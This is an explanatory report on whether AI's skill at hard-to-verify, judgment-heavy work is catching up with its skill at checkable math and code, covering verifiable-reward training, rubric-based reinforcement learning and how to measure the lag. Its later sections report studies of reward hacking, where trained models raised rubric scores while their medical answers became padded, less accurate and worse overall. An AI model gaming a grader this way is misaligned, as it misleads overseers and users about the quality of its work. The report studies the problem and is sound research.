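# Signs that AI progress on hard-to-verify skills is catching up with verifiable domains

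## Why does AI lag on work that is hard to check, and why might that buy time?

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved fastest at work a machine can check, such as code that can be tested and mathematical proofs that software can verify. They have improved more slowly at work whose quality is a matter of judgment, such as choosing a research direction or planning a negotiation. Researchers call tasks easy to verify when someone can check the results reliably and with little effort, and hard to verify when the results are laborious, slow or contentious to judge. The lag is how long AI takes to reach a given standard, relative to people, on hard-to-verify work after reaching it on easy-to-verify work.

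People concerned with AI safety care about the lag because some of the capabilities they fear most seem to need judgment. If so, those capabilities will arrive later than AI's record in mathematics and code suggests, giving society extra time to prepare, which this report calls buffer time. The amount of buffer time depends on whether the lag is holding or shrinking.

AI has advanced very far on work that can be checked. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, is about the distribution of the prime numbers, according to Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Within a day, dozens of people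 had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Even within mathematics, though, the part that a machine could check came first. There was no human-readable paper, and as Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks establish the result without explaining it.

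### Training on answers that a program can check

Much of this strength comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, the model receives a fixed reward when a check finds its answer correct and nothing otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a large-scale version, which runs as a loop, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

1. The model attempts the same problem 16 times, each time writing out its reasoning and then a final answer.
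2. A simple program checks each attempt, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code against test cases.
3. Each attempt gets a reward, which the system then rescales against the rest of the group.
4. An update to the model's internal weights makes the better attempts more likely in future and the worse ones less likely.

The rescaling in step 3 is a short formula. If attempt *i* earned reward *r*ᵢ, its score is

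*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct layout, which this example leaves out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

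DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this training on a model called R1-Zero, skipping the usual stage of imitating human demonstrations. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Mathematics and code suit the training loop because nobody has to grade the answers. Helen Toner (2025) explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if people must grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay for, and harder work needs graders who are harder to find. An automatic check removes that limit, and computing power becomes the main constraint. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that such a check returns the same score every time and is hard to game, provided that passing it means reaching the goal.

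Where no program can check the answers, developers have long used reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model learns which answers people prefer, then scores new ones. DeepSeek used this method for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that longer training on such scores could lead to reward hacking. In reward hacking, the model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained only on rule-based rewards, was weak at writing and open-ended questions. Even a sound automatic check measures only part of what people want from an answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists helpfulness, safety, tone and style among the qualities such checks miss.

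Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this pattern into a general claim, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, not only passed or failed.

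Wei's evidence is limited for something called a "law". His main support is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The mechanism is more convincing than the track record. In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy explains that a model can practise a task if it can restart it, attempt it many times and get an automatic reward. Other skills have to come from imitation or from generalisation, which nobody can guarantee in advance.

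### A second advantage, while the model works

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that easy checking helps both during training and when the finished model is in use ("SWE" is software engineering). An agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser, can write tests for its program, run them, fix what fails and repeat. Greenblatt's agents prioritised badly and stopped too early on very large software projects, yet they still did months' worth of useful work because they could fix the mistakes their tests revealed.

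This leads him to sort tasks into three tiers:

1. tasks that are easy and cheap to check, so that the model can test its own work as it goes;
2. tasks that the developer can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the model cannot easily check for itself;
3. tasks that are harder to check for everyone.

Forecasting would fall in the middle tier. A developer can score a model's forecasts of events that have already happened, but a model answering a question about next year can't check its answer. Greenblatt's impression, based on his own experience with the systems and not on measurement, is that performance drops much more between the top and middle tiers than between the middle and bottom. If he is right, a new way of grading open-ended work in training would only move that work from the bottom tier to the middle, where the gain is smaller. The larger gap would remain until models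 can tell good work from bad while they are doing it.

Some of what he saw may have happened because projects with thorough tests are also easy to split up. A newcomer can fix one failing test and leave, so many people with a few days each could perhaps finish the whole project, though they would do the parts the tests don't cover clumsily. To the extent that agents succeed for this reason, their results on huge projects should carry over poorly to work that somebody has to understand as a whole.

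Greenblatt uses "taste" and "judgment" to mean making good calls in cases that are not straightforward. Poor judgment was his biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small research projects in AI safety. The agents chose somewhat badly or mistook poor results for good ones, and he often compensated by having them do far more low-value work than a good researcher would bother with. He thinks judgment comes from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning in the field concerned. He sees little transfer of taste between fields, so he thinks judgment outside the heavily trained fields improves at roughly the pace of pretraining. He estimates that this is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall, and also slower than progress in general skill at acting as an agent.

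These are one experienced user's guesses, and the ratio is especially uncertain. Greenblatt expected that pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, which could shrink the obstacle quickly. His explanation also implies that the size of the lag depends on how developers allocate their computing power.

### What makes work hard to check

"Hard to verify" covers several different difficulties, and a task can be hard to verify even when it has a definite answer. Toner gives the example of a chemist asking whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance. The question has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. Conversely, a poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, but it is easy to check against the list.

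The chemistry question is hard because checking the answer is expensive. Much of AI research has the same problem. Researchers may be unable to tell whether a change makes a full-scale training run more efficient unless they pay for large experiments. More funding can remove much of this difficulty, so expense is probably the first obstacle to checking that will be overcome.

Other checks are slow. Wei's example is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. Business strategies and political forecasts also have to wait for events to show how good they were. Developers can avoid some of the delay by training on past cases with known outcomes, but this doesn't work for new situations. If each round of training has to wait two years for results, developers won't complete many rounds.

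Contested work is harder still, because experts may disagree about whether a line of research is promising even after the results are in. More money and time do not help much, because there is no agreed standard to reward, and any grader a developer builds will reflect somebody's opinion.

Work is also hard to check when its quality depends on context that the grader lacks, such as what the client really wanted or what the rest of a company's code requires. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy when the goal is unclear or when it is hard to tell whether someone has met it. The post suggests asking engineers to help grade tasks they have just finished, since they already have the context and can judge an AI's attempt with much less effort. It also points out that long human jobs tend to be fuzzier, and that benchmarks rarely include fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade. Benchmark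 scores may therefore overstate what AI can do on long jobs.

A single task can have all of these problems. Choosing a research direction, for example, is slow and often expensive to evaluate, experts dispute the result, and the right choice depends on what a particular team can do. One new training method is unlikely to solve all of these problems.

### The argument for buffer time

Written out as premises, the safety argument is short.

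1. Some of the most dangerous things that AI might do, such as directing AI research without people or out-planning a government, need good judgment.
2. AI's judgment lags behind its skill at easy-to-verify work.
3. Further gains on easy-to-verify work, including AI that speeds up AI research, will not quickly close the lag.

If all three hold, those capabilities arrive later than a forecast drawn from mathematics and code would say.

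Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes an unusually full case for the third premise. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that the material for practice does not exist for most work outside coding. The internet has endless commentary on negotiation and war, but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing them. Reed thinks simulation cannot supply this material, because the missing facts include the reactions of customers, voters and enemies, which do not exist until someone acts. On this view, an AI company that automated its own research behind closed doors would improve its AI's test scores without the AI gaining the skills, which would come later through slow and expensive use in the real world.

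One objection to Reed's argument is that future systems may learn on the job, as capable people do in unfamiliar settings, and need very little practice beforehand. Reed answers that nobody can develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on. His answer is not much more than plausible, and he warns readers that he advances his claims "often flippantly". His argument also gives less reason to expect extra time as companies deploy their models more widely, because he expects deployment to supply the missing signal.

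The first premise fails for some dangers. An attack on a computer system either works or does not, so hacking is relatively easy to verify, and Greenblatt already found agents quite good at it. The lag on hard-to-check work therefore buys no time against hacking. AI research is a less clear case. Greenblatt believes that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, which fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up a great deal while people supplied the ideas. Evidence about AI's research judgment and strategic skill is most relevant to this premise. If AI research sped up sharply while AI's judgment stayed poor, that would be strong evidence against it.

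The signs relevant to the second premise come from comparing human reviewers' ratings of AI-written software with the results of automatic tests, and agents' performance on freelance jobs, research choices and forecasts with their performance on mathematics and code. Such comparisons can mislead when work is graded only as pass or fail. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two players argue over which digit an image shows. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but when scored against a list of 14 requirements, the attempts had been improving since GPT-3.5. The paper adds that in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to train on because the early attempts were too poor for any check to tell apart, like the 16 wrong answers above. This is one coding task with three attempts per model,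 and a task with 14 checkable requirements is not very hard to verify. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that a run of unusable research ideas means nothing is improving.

We can test the third premise by checking whether new training methods work on open-ended tasks and whether training on mathematics and code improves judgment in other areas.

Even if all the premises hold, the delay helps only if people can use it to prepare. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* examines the order in which areas of AI research will speed up tenfold thanks to AI, and considers a world much safer if safety problems get solved before capabilities take off. The lag could produce the opposite order. Capabilities work often has a measurable score to improve, while much safety work is hard to train AI to do because people disagree about what counts as doing it well. AI's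 poor judgment would then delay safety work as well as dangerous capabilities.

### Two ways the lag could shrink

Toner posed two questions in 2025 that are still a useful way to divide the subject. The first is which fields besides mathematics and code let developers automatically grade answers to hard problems. The second is how much AI's improvement on work that developers can grade carries over to work they can't.

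Preparation can make more kinds of work easy to grade. Wei notes that an answer key or a good set of test cases makes a tedious check trivial, and has to be written only once. For work without an answer key, developers can use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, sometimes against a written list of criteria. The judge doesn't need to be able to do the work itself, just as a person who can't design a logo can usually spot an amateurish one. Toner worries that the judge's grades may not match the quality people care about, and that developers can only find out where they do by trying it in each field. Users could also grade work by marking whether an agent did what they asked, which is one form that Reed's signal from deployment could take.

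Spillover would be easier for developers, who could keep training where checks are easy and still see gains elsewhere. Toner saw some signs of it. Models trained mostly on mathematics and code had learned to break a problem into pieces and to notice a mistake, back up and try again, which is useful in almost any field. But outsiders have trouble telling the two routes apart. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, did well on work far from mathematics. Toner could not tell whether OpenAI had found a way to grade browsing at scale or had only needed to give a little browsing practice to a model that already reasoned well.

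She guessed that a combination of the routes would work. She expected automatic grading to reach some new fields, though only a small share of what people want from AI, and expected enough spillover that small, hand-picked sets of examples would suffice for much of the rest. She left open how small and how broad those sets could be. The lag could close quickly if one set can teach a model to run an online business, but it will close one job at a time if booking a flight and scheduling a meeting each need their own set.

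## What would show the gap closing, rather than AI improving everywhere?

Outsiders will see higher scores on work that needs judgment whether developers learn to grade more kinds of work or gains spill over from mathematics and code. Higher scores alone don't show that the gap is closing, because scores on easy-to-verify work are rising too. If this year's model writes somewhat better research proposals than last year's but is far better at proving theorems, its judgment may have fallen further behind.

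AI usually improves everywhere at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that a single dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores across many benchmarks. Benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, Epoch AI puts the typical agreement at 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. Most of these benchmarks are easy to grade, so the figures don't show how closely judgment tracks other skills. Even so, a better score on a judgment-heavy test is unsurprising if the model has improved at nearly everything.

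### Level, rate and lag

Three comparisons are possible.

- The gap in level is the difference between the two scores on one date.
- The difference in rate is how much faster one score improves than the other over the same period.
- The lag in time compares dates instead of scores. If AI reaches standard *x* on hard-to-verify and easy-to-verify work at dates *t*ₕ(*x*) and *t*ₑ(*x*), the lag is *L*(*x*) = *t*ₕ(*x*) − *t*ₑ(*x*).

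Different measures of a gap can point in different directions. Sicherl (2003), in *Different Statistical Measures Provide Different Perspectives on Digital Divide*, compared internet use in North America and Western Europe. In 1998 North America had 311 users per 1,000 people and Western Europe had 106. The projections for 2005 were 721 and 530. On these figures, the absolute gap barely changed, from 205 to 191 users per 1,000 people, while North America's relative lead fell from 194% to 36%. Yet Europe's lag in time grew from 3.0 years to 4.2.

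Europe was growing faster than North America in the same years, but more slowly than North America had grown at the same level. Going from 300 to 400 users per 1,000 took North America 1.1 years and Europe 1.6. A lag shrinks only when the follower makes the same gain in less time than the leader did. For the lag in AI to shrink, judgment has to improve faster than mathematics and code did at the same standard, not just faster than they are improving now.

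### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the best model's score rises over one year from 60% to 80% on a benchmark with automatic tests, and from 3% to 12% on one with human judges. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

| Invented figures | Automatic tests | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the start | 60% | 3% |
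| Score a year later | 80% | 12% |
| Gain in points | 20 | 9 |
| Odds at the start | 1.5 | 0.031 |
| Odds a year later | 4.0 | 0.136 |
| Rise in odds | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |

The gap in level has widened from 57 points to 68, but the odds of success have risen faster on the human-judged work. The lag could have grown or shrunk. Scores on the human-judged benchmark took twelve months to rise from 3% to 12%. If a given score represents the same standard on both benchmarks, the lag has grown by six months if the tested benchmark's scores once made that rise in six months, and shrunk by six if they took eighteen.

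Percentage points are the right measure when every extra success is worth the same. A company deciding how much work to hand over to AI cares that it can now do 9 more of every 100 judgment-heavy jobs and 20 more of every 100 other jobs. But percentage points are a bad measure of the rate of improvement, because scores follow an S-shaped curve. Near 0% almost every task is too hard, and near 100% almost every task is too easy, so a model can improve a lot with little change in its score. *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates the loss of precision near the top. On one hard mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% fixes a model's position on Epoch's general capability scale to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4.

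Odds correct for the curve if it has a particular shape, the logistic, which Epoch AI fits to each benchmark in its capability index. If *p* is the score, *C* the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* the steepness of its curve, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*).

On any one benchmark, equal gains in capability then multiply the odds by the same factor, whether the score started at 3% or 60%. Odds are therefore better for comparing rates of improvement when the starting scores are far apart.

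The comparison is still fragile, because benchmarks differ in steepness (*α*). In the example, the logarithm of the odds rises by 1.48 on the human-judged benchmark and 0.98 on the tested one, a ratio of about 1.5. If the human-judged benchmark is 1.5 times as steep, both results reflect the same gain in capability, and the human-judged skill has not caught up. Differences of that size are realistic, since *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Low scores are also noisy. If the human-judged benchmark has 100 tasks, its starting score of 3% is three successes. Two more lucky successes at the start would have reduced the rise in odds to a factor of 2.6, slightly less than on the tested benchmark.

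One way around the problem is to compare the human-judged benchmark with an easy-to-verify one that started from a similar score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a furniture test in which models reason about photographs of IKEA parts. Scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If scores on a human-judged benchmark took two years to rise that much, the progress would look impressive but would still be slower than progress on checkable work.

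### Measuring the lag in months

For buffer time, the lag is the measure that matters. It also doesn't depend on the choice of units, because rescaling a benchmark changes the size of every gap on it but not the date on which a model reaches a given level of performance. However, it is hard to find a level that means the same thing in verifiable and hard-to-verify domains. Scoring 12% on two unrelated benchmarks is not the same achievement, so the standard has to refer to people, for example matching the median professional in the field.

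*How far behind are open models?* shows how to measure the lag in an easier case, where both groups of models take the same tests. It compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. On most benchmarks, it sets a threshold every five percentage points and measures how long after a closed model first crosses each one an open model does too. The lag is about 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions.

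This method can measure the full length of a lag only after it has ended. The most interesting lags in judgment are still ongoing, so the method gives only a minimum for them. If AI had matched good professionals at coding 20 months ago and still hadn't at research planning, the lag would be at least 20 months, but we couldn't set a maximum.

The same gap in level can equal more or fewer months, depending on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models have averaged 8 points behind closed ones on its index, or four months. If closed models had been improving half as fast, the same 8 points would have equaled about eight months.

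### Jumps that come from the way people keep score

When a score jumps after years near zero, the cause is sometimes the metric rather than a breakthrough. Suppose a model's work has an underlying quality *Z*, and a benchmark counts a success only when *Z* is above a threshold *τ*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reported score is then the probability that *Z* > *τ*, which can jump while *Z* rises steadily.

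Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked this out for answers with several parts. If a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and only a wholly correct answer counts, its accuracy over *L* parts is roughly *p*ᴸ. (This treats errors as independent, which they admit is not quite true.) With 14 parts, raising *p* from 50% to 80% lifts the score from almost nothing to 4%, and raising it to 95% lifts the score to 49%.

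"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by how many corrections each answer needed, and the sudden jumps in score became smooth curves. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to do better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

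Some jumps remain even on smooth measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used such measures and found that scores on two exams began to rise only after the model's pretraining error fell below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random choices made during training, and found that their results at addition fell into separate clusters even on a smooth measure. So although a flat pass rate can hide progress, researchers need to measure that progress before claiming it.

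### Fourteen requirements and twelve models

The experiment with 12 models from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, introduced in the previous section, measured it directly on one piece of research, a 2018 study by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. In the study, a small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each player picks its moves by searching through possible continuations of the game. A correct reproduction needs a working judge and a working game, which the researcher broke down into the 14 requirements.

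The failures changed over the three years. GPT-3 strayed from the task almost immediately. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier, but either didn't train it properly on sparse pixels or made the players move at random. GPT-4 got neither half of the task right, and GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholder functions. The reasoning model o1 built a real search and debate in one of its three attempts. Code from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. Recording only passes and failures would have hidden nearly all of the earlier progress.

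The 14 requirements could not rank the earliest attempts, but the same requirements later separated good attempts from bad. The researcher therefore concludes that the obstacle had been "the attempts, not the task".

That is probably right for this task, but this task was always fairly easy to check. It involves writing code to reproduce a published result, and a competent engineer in 2023 could have written the 14 requirements and used them to grade a colleague. The models weren't good enough then for the checks to be useful. Choosing a research direction is different, because experts may not agree on the requirements, and better attempts won't settle that disagreement.

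Partial credit can also overstate a model's ability. The missing minus sign might make the model fail only one requirement out of 14, yet it ruins the experiment. The study also had no easy-to-verify task for comparison, so it shows steady improvement but not that hard-to-verify skills are catching up.

A harder test of the claim would use open-ended work, such as research proposals from several generations of models. Experts would compare the proposals in pairs without knowing which model wrote each one. If they agreed on which of two bad proposals was better, progress would be measurable long before any proposal was worth funding. Disagreement even about the good proposals would mean that the task itself makes progress hard to measure.

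### False alarms and missed alarms

Several things can make AI's judgment appear to catch up when it hasn't.

- The grader may be lenient, as one automated judge of freelance work turned out to be. Asking people to regrade old and new work together, without the models' names, would expose this.
- The newer model may have had a larger budget. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* recommends recording the combined cost of human and AI labour on each task, which would let readers compare results at equal cost.
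- The scaffold may have improved, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. That is a real gain for users, but only running the old model in the new scaffold shows how much of it belongs to the model.
- Test questions may have leaked into training. In the comparison of open and closed models, the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Leaks, or training aimed at the public tests, may therefore have hidden nearly half of it.
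- Someone may have rewritten the task to make it checkable. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes that an engineer note a rough intent before starting a job, and that an AI expand the note into a full specification once the job is done. Some of the judgment about what to build may then end up in the specification, and the model being tested no longer has to supply it.
- The easy-to-verify benchmark may have run out of room. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Against a stalled score like that, almost anything would seem to be catching up.

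Other problems have the opposite effect and hide real catching up. The main one is strict pass marks, for the reasons the debate experiment illustrates. Small benchmarks can also hide progress, because a model that succeeds on 3% of tasks has a 40% chance of failing all 30 in a short test, and will then look no better than one that can't do the work at all. Leaked test material in easy-to-verify domains inflates the scores that judgment has to catch up with. OpenAI found that models had trained on some of SWE-bench Verified's problems and solutions.

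### Early signs and late signs

Some signs would appear before AI does judgment-heavy work well. One is a training method that reliably improves open-ended answers. Another is failed attempts meeting a growing share of a task's requirements. These early signs leave the most time to act, but they are also the most prone to false alarms, because a model can learn to score well with the grader used in training without doing better work. They deserve more weight if the gain also appears with a grader not used in training and on work unlike the training tasks.

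Late signs of the gap closing come from people accepting AI work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) asked whether AI-written code was good enough to merge into a real project. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests making more use of places where people already judge each other's work, such as law reviews, short-story competitions and best-paper awards at conferences. As a precedent, official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

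Acceptance by journals and clients is harder to fake than a benchmark score, though it also depends on how tired the reviewers are and whether the rules allow AI entries. The larger drawback is that by the time they routinely accept AI's judgment-heavy work, much of the buffer time will be gone.

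## Can reinforcement learning now train open-ended skills?

Reinforcement learning can now improve answers that no program can check, and both human readers and AI graders have confirmed some of the gains. These gains are smaller and less reliable than those from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on answers that can be checked automatically. Most of the published evidence comes from fairly small models writing single answers, such as a short story or a reply to a medical question. In some experiments, the answers got worse while the training score kept rising.

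Most of the new methods start from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing. The finest-grained rubrics consist of yes-or-no questions, which suit training because a language model can answer "does the reply mention a second opinion?" far more reliably than "how good is this reply?"

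### From a list of criteria to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version developed at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

1. A strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
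2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. An LLM judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A weighted sum turns the decisions into one reward per answer.
5. The system rescales the rewards within the group and updates the model, just as in RLVR.

If *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion, the reward for an answer judged on *k* criteria is

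*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ).

RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, that the final answer is correct.

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose someone asks what to do about a headache after a fall, and the rubric has one criterion of each kind. A good answer names the signs that call for urgent care (1.0), asks about blood-thinning medicine (0.7) and uses plain language (0.3). The weights add up to 2.0. Four invented answers would score like this.

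| Answer | Urgent signs | Blood thinners | Plain language | Reward | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| B | no | yes | yes | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| D | no | no | yes | 0.15 | −1.39 |

The update makes answers like C much more likely and answers like D much less likely. Answer A beats B only because someone gave urgent signs more weight than blood thinners, so the judgment in this kind of training comes largely from whoever writes the criteria and sets the weights. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge all the criteria and asking for one overall mark out of ten. That version did best in their tests, and they found that fixed weights could be brittle.

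Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They tested its medical skills on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, compared with training on a judge's single mark out of ten. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was up to 7%.

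A smaller experiment separated the sources of the improvement. It used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and another 1,000 for testing.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
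| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using either a rubric or a reference answer raised the score about 8 points above the baseline, and using both raised it 12. Rubrics written by a model worked as well as those written by physicians, so writing criteria need not be expensive where good answers already exist. A new research problem has no reference answer, so its rubric has to be written and used without one.

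GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during training and in the main HealthBench test, so part of the gain may be reward hacking. The multiple-choice result doesn't have this problem, but multiple-choice answers are easy to verify.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Researchers at Scale AI, including Gunjal, later examined this weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two failures. A grader can give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or an answer can meet the criteria and still be worse because the rubric leaves out something important.

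The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on medical questions and separately on science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini again, and one with a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just started to earn credit for and calculated the share of that credit that all three panel members rejected.

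With the weak grader, the undeserved share of new credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In weak-grader medical runs with models two and four times as large, the undeserved share rose by about as much as in the original run.

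The graders made the same kinds of mistake throughout. In about a third of the 53,447 cases, a criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit for an answer that met only some of them. In another third, the grader credited something that the answer only implied. In most of the rest, the answer was on the right topic but never made the required point. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions, so better graders reduce this failure but don't remove it.

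The result for the other failure is more troubling. On the medical questions, after training with the strong grader, three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the answers had changed.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
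|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics, which gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to errors or faults it should avoid. Listing the facts a good medical answer mentions is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. In the headache example, answer C would still earn 1.00 if it were three times as long and included bad advice about painkillers. The researchers call the link between the rubric weights and the model's answers only a correlation, because they did not retrain the model with a better-balanced rubric.

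There are good reasons to be cautious about the 78.4% figure. The judges were AI models, not doctors, and were instructed to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is reasonable, but it favours the starting model's style. Each configuration had only one training run. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. Excluding ties, the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model on about 57% of prompts there, and the average overall rating fell by only 0.24. The study shows convincingly that a rubric score and overall quality can move in opposite directions, but not how often this happens in well-designed training.

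When the researchers put the criteria into the starting model's instructions, the panel gave its medical answers 0.75 out of 1. Without the criteria it scored 0.25, and training with the weak grader never raised its score above 0.38. The model could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it left much of it out unless given the criteria. That is closer to a lack of judgment than to a lack of knowledge, and training only partly corrected it.

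### How to read a rising rubric score

A rise in the training grader's score is very weak evidence of better work. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, this score peaked at the last measurement or the one before it. It therefore gave no sign that training should stop, even in the runs with weak graders, where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

If a strong grader that wasn't used in training confirms the rise in rubric score, the model probably meets more of the listed criteria. But finding out whether its answers are better overall requires comparing them without the rubric and without knowing which model wrote them. Two simpler checks are the length of the answers and the share of the rubric that can count against an answer. If the answers have nearly tripled in length and nine-tenths of the rubric rewards answers just for including certain content, most of the rise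 could come from padding.

The same caution applies to tests that use rubrics. About three-quarters of HealthBench's weight rewards responses for including something, so a model trained on similar checklists may gain there partly by being more exhaustive. Scores that companies report using different graders also aren't directly comparable. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, checked 100 grading decisions against human ones and found that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one.

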